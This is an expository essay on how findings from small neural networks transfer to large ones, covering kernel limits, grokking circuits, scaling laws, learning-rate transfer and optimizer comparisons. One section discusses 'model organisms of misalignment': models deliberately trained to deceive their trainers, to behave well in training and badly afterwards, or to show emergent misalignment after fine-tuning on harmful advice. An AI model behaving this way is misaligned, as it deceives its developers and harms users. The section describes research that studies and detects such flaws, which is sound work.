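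In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how much worse a network's kernel approximation performs than the network itself. They trained an image network to tell dogs from horses in small synthetic pictures, then trained its kernel approximations on the same task. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images.

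| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| The network itself | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The network kept its advantage when the researchers changed its width, learning rate and training method. When they fixed the training set at 4,000 images and kept widening the network, its error fell at first, then rose towards the kernel's. They used the scaling that leads to the kernel limit, so this doesn't show that width is harmful in general. Nor did they claim that the result would hold for every dataset. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) later found a similar transition, in which feature learning seems to diminish beyond a certain model size.

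Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a solvable model in which the features can change. A number β describes how well the initial kernel suits the task, and is lower for harder tasks. With fixed features, the loss falls with training time as t^(−β). With feature learning, the exponent becomes

2β/(1 + β)

if β is below 1, and otherwise stays the same. For β = 0.5 it rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Real datasets tend to have β below 1, so feature learning should usually help.

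The new exponent matched the results for networks trained on a million generated images of handwritten digits. On a set of about five million small pictures of objects, the network followed the prediction at first, then improved faster than predicted. The model may have underestimated this improvement because it lets a network combine its initial features in new proportions but not create entirely new ones. *Spectral Reach* (2026) still describes how feature learning fits into such scaling theories as an open question.

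The kernel's failure is similar to mean-field theory's wrong value for β in magnets and fluids. Both approximations correctly predict a power law but get the power wrong, so their errors grow with scale. Theorists also know that mean-field theory leaves out correlated fluctuations in a magnet and that the kernel leaves out changes in a network's features. The kernel even has a rough counterpart to the Ginzburg criterion. Vyas and colleagues point out that it is accurate when a network's width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is nearly always much smaller.

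Xenon and carbon dioxide share an exponent, but no such shared exponent is known for networks. In the dogs-and-horses experiment, changing only the learning rate moved the exponent between 0.262 and 0.333. The kernel's 0.213 is therefore a wrong prediction about one network on one task, rather than about a whole class of systems. It would still badly mislead an engineer who used it to decide how much data to collect.

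### Which details don't matter?

Physicists can rely on the Ising model's exponents for fluids because the renormalisation group shows which details of a fluid become irrelevant at large scales. Theorists have worked out parts of a similar argument for neural networks.

Roberts treats each layer as a step in zooming out, from pixels to broader properties of an image. He describes equations he developed with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin for how the statistics of the units change from one layer to the next. Departures from infinite-width behaviour grow in proportion to depth divided by width. This ratio is 0.01 for a depth of 100 and a width of 10,000, which Simon gives as typical of a large language model. Under these equations, activation functions fall into universality classes, and within each class only a few numbers describing the function matter in deep networks. This is an example of irrelevant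 detail, but the choice of activation function is a small part of what distinguishes one trained network from another.

In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) study learning in slightly nonlinear networks trained on data that follow power laws. Their method classifies changes to the network as relevant or irrelevant, and they find a form of universality when data are plentiful. They claim only "weak forms of universality" for real datasets and networks.

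Nobody has a comparable result for a language model trained on ordinary text. A full counterpart would let researchers say which differences between two networks fade as both grow, and how fast, as physicists can for systems in the Ising class.

### Networks that resemble one another

Researchers can also look for universality without a theory, as Guggenheim did when he compared the densities of different fluids. Some image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Convolutional networks and transformers, though very different in design, recognise images about equally well when researchers match their data, computation and training methods. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. They proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis,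 which holds that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world.

The last of these findings depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that width distorts the usual scores even for unrelated networks, and that searching many layers for the best match inflates them. After correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared. Local agreement remained, meaning that different networks tend to place the same items close together.

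Similar training data could explain much of the resemblance. Josh Albrecht of Imbue remarked that a network trained only on red images and one trained only on blue images could not possibly end up the same. If the resemblance comes from the data, findings may still carry over between networks trained on similar material. But researchers could not then treat the data as an irrelevant detail, and a small network trained on an artificial task may not belong to the same class as a frontier model.

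### When the larger system is simpler

Simon and colleagues expect small networks to be harder to understand than large ones, unlike atoms, where hydrogen is easier to understand than iron. They think their theory will fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. Simon told Imbue that no one can say much about a network of width ten, or about a glass containing 100 water molecules, because so much depends on the starting conditions. If units varied independently, the average over ten of them would typically fluctuate about 32% as much as a single unit, and the average over 10,000 only 1% as much.

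This expectation rests on what the paper calls the Discretization Hypothesis, that finite networks approximate an ideal infinite one, much as an engineer's mesh approximates a continuous steel beam. Finite size would then save money but generally make the network worse. Simon and his collaborators have shown this for a class of models with fixed random features. The dogs-and-horses experiment looks like a counterexample, since networks of moderate width did better than the infinitely wide kernel. A defender can reply that the kernel is the wrong infinite limit, and that a limit with feature learning might do at least as well. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that researchers could not get any other way.

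If the hypothesis is right, the simplest stand-in for a frontier model may be an infinite network. Shrinking a network until researchers can inspect every unit may make it harder to describe with a general theory, although they can still work out in detail how that particular network solves its task.

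## Small trained networks as laboratory organisms

Researchers who study the inner workings of individual networks tend to compare their work with biology rather than physics. The comparison is older than deep learning. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod said in 1965 that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence when he had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on correspondence chess.

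### From chess to handwritten digits

Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains why chess attracted AI researchers. It has exact rules and a clear goal, and its board of 64 squares is easy to represent in a computer. Many people also regarded chess as the height of human reasoning, so a machine that played well would presumably reveal something about thought in general.

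The winning programs relied on minimax search, which looks ahead through the possible moves, assuming each side always picks its best one. Faster computers could search further ahead, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Ensmenger concludes that chess gave AI little theory and distracted researchers from methods that would have generalised better. Working with flies also biased genetics, towards inheritance and away from embryos. But what geneticists learned about inheritance in flies held for other animals, because they also have chromosomes. A chess program, by contrast, may have nothing in common with a person in how it plays chess.

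MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, is the usual candidate for machine learning's fruit fly. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, points out that several standard techniques began as MNIST experiments, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. A network can learn MNIST in under a minute, so a researcher can try many ideas in a day.

Greydanus thinks MNIST is flawed because almost every method does well on it, each image is fairly large at 784 numbers, and the images are hard to modify. The proposed replacement, MNIST-1D, represents each digit as a wavy line of 40 numbers. A short program generates the lines, so researchers can adjust the noise or the digit's position.

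| Type of classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |

A convolutional network looks for the same local patterns at every position. Shuffling the 40 numbers in each MNIST-1D example destroys those patterns, and only the convolutional network gets worse. MNIST-1D therefore shows the benefit of a design feature that makes almost no visible difference on MNIST.

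In another of Greydanus's experiments, an activation function tuned automatically on MNIST-1D clearly beat the standard ones there, but it was only average on MNIST and on a set of small colour photographs. Gains on a small task therefore may not carry over to other tasks. Greydanus's argument allows for this, since he wants small experiments to guide large ones, much as the yeast and fly genomes helped researchers analyse the human genome.

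### Dissecting a network that adds

Chris Olah is a pioneer of interpretability, research that explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. His notes, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), liken neural networks to a newly discovered alien organism and the people who study them to early anatomists. Olah kept finding the same features in different networks and compared this to convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins separately evolved echolocation. He described the analogies as speculative.

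The best-known dissection is of a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network had one layer with 512 hidden units and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

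The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the method to a clock. On a circle of 113 steps, moving 55 steps and then another 71 ends at step 13, with no need to divide. To do this, the network converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs using a standard identity,

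cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single value of k, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. For k = 14, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 21 only about 1.4.

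Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. They also blocked the ten signals, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, through which the hidden units affect the answer. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from rating all 113 answers equally likely.

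The researchers could then look for the same mechanism earlier in training. It began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network did well on new sums. The sudden improvement came after about 9,400 passes, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. But the researchers could not predict when this would happen, and analysing one small network on one task took a lot of manual work.

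### One algorithm or several?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks could add in a different way. They varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much information each position takes from the others. With ordinary attention, their network used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which they called the Clock. With attention fixed so that every position counted equally, it used another method, the Pizza.

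A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs of numbers with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line it is on. This requires absolute values, which ordinary hidden units compute easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication. The Pizza's score for an answer is

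|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then near the centre. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, this formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the Clock. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of the networks with two to four layers, met a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. These percentages depend on which settings the researchers sampled, but they make it risky to treat one analyzed network as typical even of networks that do the same sum.

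Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division into Clocks and Pizzas. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined all the hidden units with the same frequency together, rather than one at a time. In both networks, over 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the filled disc that the Pizza method predicts. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. A different design that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of combining them first, produced a torus (the surface of a doughnut), but the disc is a flattened version of it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

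Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, kept the network's design the same and changed the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights. Every rule that produced grokking led to the same wave-based method, and none led to the Pizza. Their networks received the two numbers side by side, as in the design where Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found a torus. But the number of units involved varied a lot. A standard rule used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first layer, compared with 254 when each unit received an equally strong learning signal. The networks that used more units tolerated the loss of units better, while the others learned subtraction about twice as fast.

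So the answer depends on the level of description. Waves of a few frequencies appear in most of the networks that researchers have examined closely, though the count by Zhong and colleagues suggests there are many exceptions. How a network combines the waves depends on its design, or at least on how researchers describe it, and the number of units depends on the learning rule. Someone who studied only one network could not tell which of these findings were general, and biologists who had only *E. coli* had the same problem.

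The method of measurement can also hide a similarity. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, and researchers suspected a different, messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent use of every frequency to the choice of mathematical transform. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of some base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform suited to this structure, the network again showed only a few frequencies.

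### Networks with a deliberate flaw

In AI safety, "model organism" has the narrower meaning of a model that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw so that they can study it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed this usage in *Model organisms of misalignment* (2023). Misalignment means that a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Hubinger and his colleagues were especially worried about models that deceive the people who train them, and they had almost no real examples to study.

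One of their proposed experiments uses a human evaluator who likes short answers and cannot read Spanish. Researchers would train a model to please this evaluator, then ask it for a Spanish translation and see whether it gave a short, wrong one. They could also build many models that behave well in training and badly afterwards, and apply the usual safety training to all of them. If the safety training removed the flaw every time, that would be some evidence that such flaws are unlikely to arise in practice.

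A commenter on *Model organisms of misalignment* objected that these experiments involve so much "spoonfeeding" that they reveal little about what a model would do without it. Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wanted to measure how much artificial help a flaw needs, from experiments that only show the behaviour is possible to ones where it appears despite developers' efforts to prevent it. This is a reasonable answer as long as researchers report how much help they gave. But a flaw that needs little help in the laboratory could still arise in a different way in an ordinary model and respond differently to treatment.

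In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas too. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced this effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models included versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

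*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a test of three organisms, one trained on each of medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times each. Of the answers, 26.8% were misaligned for the medical organism, 34.5% for the finance organism and 27.3% for the sports organism. All three had also become more likely than the original model to favour a set of harmful answers generated by the medical organism, so the flaw was not tied to one subject. Most of their answers were still not misaligned, which makes the organisms more useful than models that constantly give misaligned answers.

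### Traces of the laboratory

Training a flaw into a model can leave other marks on it too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, and others had learned false facts or been trained to hide a secret word.

The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after its special training. At each of the first few words, they averaged the change in the activations, the outputs of units inside the network:

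δ = average of (activations after training − activations before)

The texts were unrelated to the special training, yet δ still indicated what the training was about. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice made the model respond to a request for a joke by pitching high-growth stocks.

An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind.

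This is a serious problem for anyone using the organisms to test a method of finding hidden flaws. The method might succeed by detecting the trace, then miss a flaw that a frontier model acquired during varied training. Clean laboratory conditions made the mice in the TGN1412 case misleading in a similar way.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by keeping that subject active all the time. When they removed δ, models did worse on the special training data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the trace, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents mostly failed. But the added text also weakened the false facts the training was meant to teach, especially in one Llama model. The researchers recommend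 mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the intended behaviour, and warn that there may be other artefacts they have not found.

Paul Willner's three tests for animal models of depression (face, construct and predictive validity) also help in judging emergent misalignment organisms. These organisms have fairly good face validity, since they give the kind of harmful answers that people worry about. Their construct validity is weaker, because few developers would train a model only on bad medical advice. Researchers can establish predictive validity only by trying the same detection methods and treatments on flaws that arose unprompted, but they made the organisms because they had too few such cases.

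### Where the analogy with biology breaks

Networks trained from scratch have no common ancestor, but a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of an existing model and usually stays close to it. If several model organisms fine-tuned from one Qwen model share a mechanism, they may have inherited it from that model, and another company's frontier model may lack it.

The worm's wiring diagram does not give the weights of its connections. Nanda and colleagues had full access to their network's weights, so they could run tests that no neuroscientist could run on a living animal. Even with this access, Zhong and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disagreed about whether the same two networks used different methods.

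Developers can also train a series of networks that differ mainly in size, whereas biologists cannot breed a series of animals that runs from fly to human. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them read their training data in the same order, and EleutherAI published 154 training snapshots of each model. Researchers can use these to see when a behaviour appears during training and to compare it across model sizes.

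Pythia serves much the same purpose as the standard flies that Calvin Bridges bred. In some ways it is better, because copies of a model are exact, cost almost nothing to keep and do not acquire mutations. But it shares the drawback that mouse researchers found with inbred strains, since even a thousand experiments on Pythia test only one family of models, with one general design and nearly the same data.

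Pythia may also resemble frontier models much less now than it did in 2023, because developers replace those models every few months and change how they train them. Fly research doesn't have this problem. Human biology has hardly changed since Morgan's time, so a good fly experiment from 1910 is as relevant to people now as it was then.

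## What carries over from small networks to large ones

Researchers can train a small network and a large one, measure the same thing in both and see whether the results agree. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that experiments on small networks can't replace this check, because a trend that holds across all of them may still stop at a larger size. The need for large runs is a milder form of Steel's extrapolator's circle, since a few of them can justify relying on many small ones. In most checks so far, the largest network has between one and 15 billion parameters, while some current models have a trillion or more.

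### Reusing a learning rate

The learning rate is the step size in training. If it is too small, training wastes computation, and if it is too large, the loss may diverge. The best rate usually changes with network size, and searching for it on a frontier model would cost far too much. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) proposed finding the best rate on a narrow network and reusing it on a wide one, with a method called maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

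The idea is that one training step should change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps), changes each weight by roughly η. A unit with d inputs has d weights, and because the changes all follow the same gradient, their effects mostly add up instead of cancelling. The unit's output therefore changes by about

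d × η

so η has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. A learning rate of 0.004 at a width of 256 becomes 0.0005 at a width of 2,048.

Later tests mostly support μP for width. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned networks of width 256 and found that the same settings, rescaled, were close to the best at width 2,048. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), which covers models with about 10 million to 500 million parameters, the best μP learning rate was 0.01 at three of the four sizes and 0.005 at the other. But the ordinary set-up reached a lower loss at every size, so μP made the learning rate easier to transfer without producing better models.

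Other changes can still disrupt the transfer. Longer training runs need a smaller learning rate even with μP, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that μP did not transfer well to a much deeper network, a case that μP's theory does not cover. Qiu and colleagues transferred learning rates from three layers to 192, but they needed a further correction that divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers.

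The usual explanation for why μP works may also be wrong. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, it is mainly weight decay that keeps the changes similar across widths. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also found that the assumptions fail, but emphasises the learning rate of the first layer, which turns words into numbers. Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen similarly gave the right energies for the wrong reasons. Engineers can use such a rule, but they are less able to predict when it will stop working.

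### Large-model failures in small models

Some problems seemed to affect only large models. In a 22-billion-parameter image model, the scores that control attention grew so large that each position took information from only one other, and training failed. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this failure in much smaller models by raising the learning rate. The remedy used in the large model also worked in the small ones. It rescales the two quantities that the network multiplies to get each score. The team also reproduced a second known failure, in the network's final outputs, in a model with only 2.4 million parameters.

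Every run in which the largest attention score passed 10,000 had failed, so they then fitted a curve of that score against model size to predict when larger models would fail. The curve implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would fail at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one, and it failed, with a largest score close to the predicted value.

This is better evidence than a match found afterwards. It also resembles Steel's comparative process tracing, because the researchers followed an intermediate step in the failure as well as the outcome.

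### Forecasting the loss

The best-known extrapolations in deep learning are scaling laws, which usually have the form

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other numbers to small runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Scaling laws fitted to small networks can mislead the developers of large ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computation should increase parameters much faster than data. Developers who followed this advice trained several large models on too little data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how to tune the learning rate. Scaling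 laws have also had clear successes. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted accurately from runs that used a thousandth of the computation.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, if researchers tune them heavily enough. When they tried four or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss at 268 million.

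Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Wortsman and colleagues had found that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, but they averaged the increase in loss over a thousandfold range that included very high rates, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

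Extrapolating to much larger sizes is less reliable. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on different samples of runs, the curves were close together near the data but separated at larger sizes, mainly because small models give little information about E. The same problem affected their comparison of two placements of a transformer's normalisation layers. The modern placement was better at the sizes they tested, but if each placement had its own E, the fitted curves implied that the older one would be better at large enough sizes.

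### Choosing between datasets

A developer choosing training data needs to know which dataset is better, not the exact loss. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 datasets by training models on each at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. In about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, where guessing would give 50%. Training a model at the smaller size takes roughly 2% of the computation needed at the larger one. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at a single small size.

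This measure counts correct choices directly, unlike the 86% concordance figure for animal studies. But DataDecide chose training settings by model size and used the same ones for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that developers tune a large model's settings to its data. In their experiments with a 125-million-parameter model, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset.

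They recommend training the small models with a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. After one step, the loss on held-out text changes by about

−η(g · v) + ½η² gᵀHg

where g is the gradient on the training data, v the gradient on the held-out text and H the curvature of the held-out loss. When η is tiny, only the first term matters, and it measures how well the training data match the held-out text. The second term depends more on the particular model and settings.

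Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets using models of 70 to 125 million parameters, then compared the rankings with those from a 774-million-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 when they were trained at tiny ones. They also proved a version of the result for networks with fixed random features, so a solvable model supports the practical advice to use tiny learning rates when comparing datasets with small models. Nobody has shown that the advice holds for much larger models.

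### Do speed-ups shrink with size?

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to the optimizer AdamW and found that the advantage of the best ones shrank as models grew. These optimizers, which include Muon, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as they did at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion, both below the twofold speedup that inventors of new optimizers often claim. An extrapolation put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

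Qiu and colleagues disagreed three months later. They rescaled the learning rate and weight decay for each size, and the advantage of Muon and two similar optimizers stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without rescaling, it quickly vanished. Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls so slowly with computation. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computation, then

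relative change in C ≈ 20 × relative change in loss

so settings that make the loss 2% worse cost about 40% more computation, as much as the whole speed-up. Wen and colleagues had predicted their settings for the largest models from smaller ones. They checked the predictions with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from the best.

The 2026 results make it unlikely that the advantage disappears at 7 billion.

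- In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), plain Muon was about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and a modified version 20–30% faster. The modified version also reached a lower loss at 8 billion, with settings chosen by hand.
- *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports an advantage in image generators from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each step took longer, which partly or fully cancelled the gain in training time.
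- *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports a lower loss than AdamW's in a 72-billion-parameter language model, although the Muon run also processed twice as much data per step.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models that developers have trained with Muon. This suggests that the developers found Muon worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much Muon helped.

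The benefits of stroke treatments also shrank from animal studies to early human trials, and again in larger trials. In both fields, the gains shrank partly because flawed comparisons had exaggerated them. Some animal studies lacked random assignment and blind assessment, and some new optimizers were compared with a badly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that correcting AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed on a 100-million-parameter model, which is enough to explain many of the claimed twofold gains.

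Using a small network's settings on a large one is like giving patients a dose worked out for mice. A treatment that works may fail in the trial because the dose is wrong. A method could also fail on a large network because large and small networks really do differ, as the human and mouse versions of the cystic fibrosis channel do. Engineers can separate these causes more easily than doctors can, because they can train the same large network again with different settings.

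### The same circuit at different sizes

Interpretability researchers call the parts of a network that carry out a task a circuit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model should complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, the researchers fed the rest of the network misleading activity from a sentence with the names switched, and checked that the model still did the task.

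Several of these circuits use induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they predict "B". In most of the models, induction heads formed after about 2 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), whatever the model's size.

The models, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, used much the same method to find the missing name. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. The individual heads were less stable than this method. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion training tokens but suddenly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. That model also lacked one type of head that the larger ones used, and larger models generally had larger circuits.

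The models' method for doing a task carried over to larger models better than the specific components that carry it out, as in animal development, where many of the same genes build differently organised embryos. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied methods. All Pythia models were also trained on the same data in the same order, which could explain why their induction heads form at the same time.

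Methods can transfer even when findings do not. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay on toy models in neuroscience, describes a study of a network with a single hidden neuron. Silencing one neuron or connection at a time gave a misleading picture of how the network worked. This can happen when two parts back each other up, so that removing either alone has no effect, as with the related gene that compensates for the loss of *RB1* in mice. The researchers developed a method that silences parts in different combinations, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. The tiny network was useful because they could know the right answer. Running the method on the large model showed that it was practical at that size, but they had no known answer to check it against.

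### Abilities that small models lack

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if they are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly, but in 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often came from how the abilities were scored.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that probability rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A researcher who counted only correct answers would see almost no progress and then a jump, although measuring p would show steady improvement.

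DataDecide shows that changing how performance is measured can make small models more useful for choosing a large model's training data, but does not always do so. On two programming benchmarks, small models were almost useless for this choice when the researchers counted correct answers, but picked the better dataset about 80% of the time when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks unless the researchers also scored the large models by probability. Lourie and colleagues cite an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and add that carefully chosen measures can reduce the irregularity but not remove it.

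I think the scoring explains many of the jumps, but this explanation doesn't solve the problem for someone who wants to study the ability itself. A small model that gives a correct program a slightly higher probability still can't write the program, and may have no complete circuit for doing so.

Some findings reverse as models get larger. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion, by 28 percentage points on average. The researchers chose these problems because small models did better on them, which probably exaggerates the gap.

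Other effects weaken as models grow. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that use software tools and tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail. The effect behind this tendency shrank with size in every model family tested. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers declined to guess whether the effect would eventually disappear, or at what size.

### The record so far

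| Comparison | Sizes (parameters unless stated) | How well small predicted large |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate with μP (Qiu and colleagues) | Width 256 to 2,048 | Close to the best |
| Training failure (Wortsman and colleagues) | Smaller models to 4.8B | Failure predicted, then confirmed |
| Loss (Lourie and colleagues) | 4–34M to 268M | Accurate, but only after heavy tuning |
| Better of two datasets (Magnusson and colleagues) | 150M to 1B | Right in about 80% of pairs |
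| Ranking of datasets (Wang and colleagues) | 70–125M to 774M | Correlation below 0.75, or above 0.92 with tiny learning rates |
| Speed-up over AdamW (Wen and colleagues) | 0.1B to 1.2B | Fell from 1.4 to 1.1 times |
| Speed-up with rescaled settings (Qiu and colleagues) | 190M to 1.4B | Stayed near 1.4 times |
| Muon in image generators (*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*) | 1.3B to 15B | Lower loss per step at every size |
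| Circuit for the missing name (Tigges and colleagues) | 160M to 2.8B | Similar method, different parts |
| Silencing parts in combination (The Transmitter) | One hidden neuron to 56B | Usable, but no known answer to check |
| Repeating a failed command (*Feedback That Backfires*) | Up to 1.7B | Effect shrank with size |
| Problems where small models win (*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*) | Up to 10B against at least 70B | Order reversed on 7.7% of problems |

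Findings about the training process have carried over most reliably, especially when researchers knew how a setting should change with size. Rankings have transferred fairly well, as have the mechanisms of simple tasks. The size of a benefit carries over less reliably, and small models can't show how a larger one does something they can't do. Results may also fail to carry over when the training data changes. König and colleagues cite several studies in which a scaling law held only while the data mix stayed the same.

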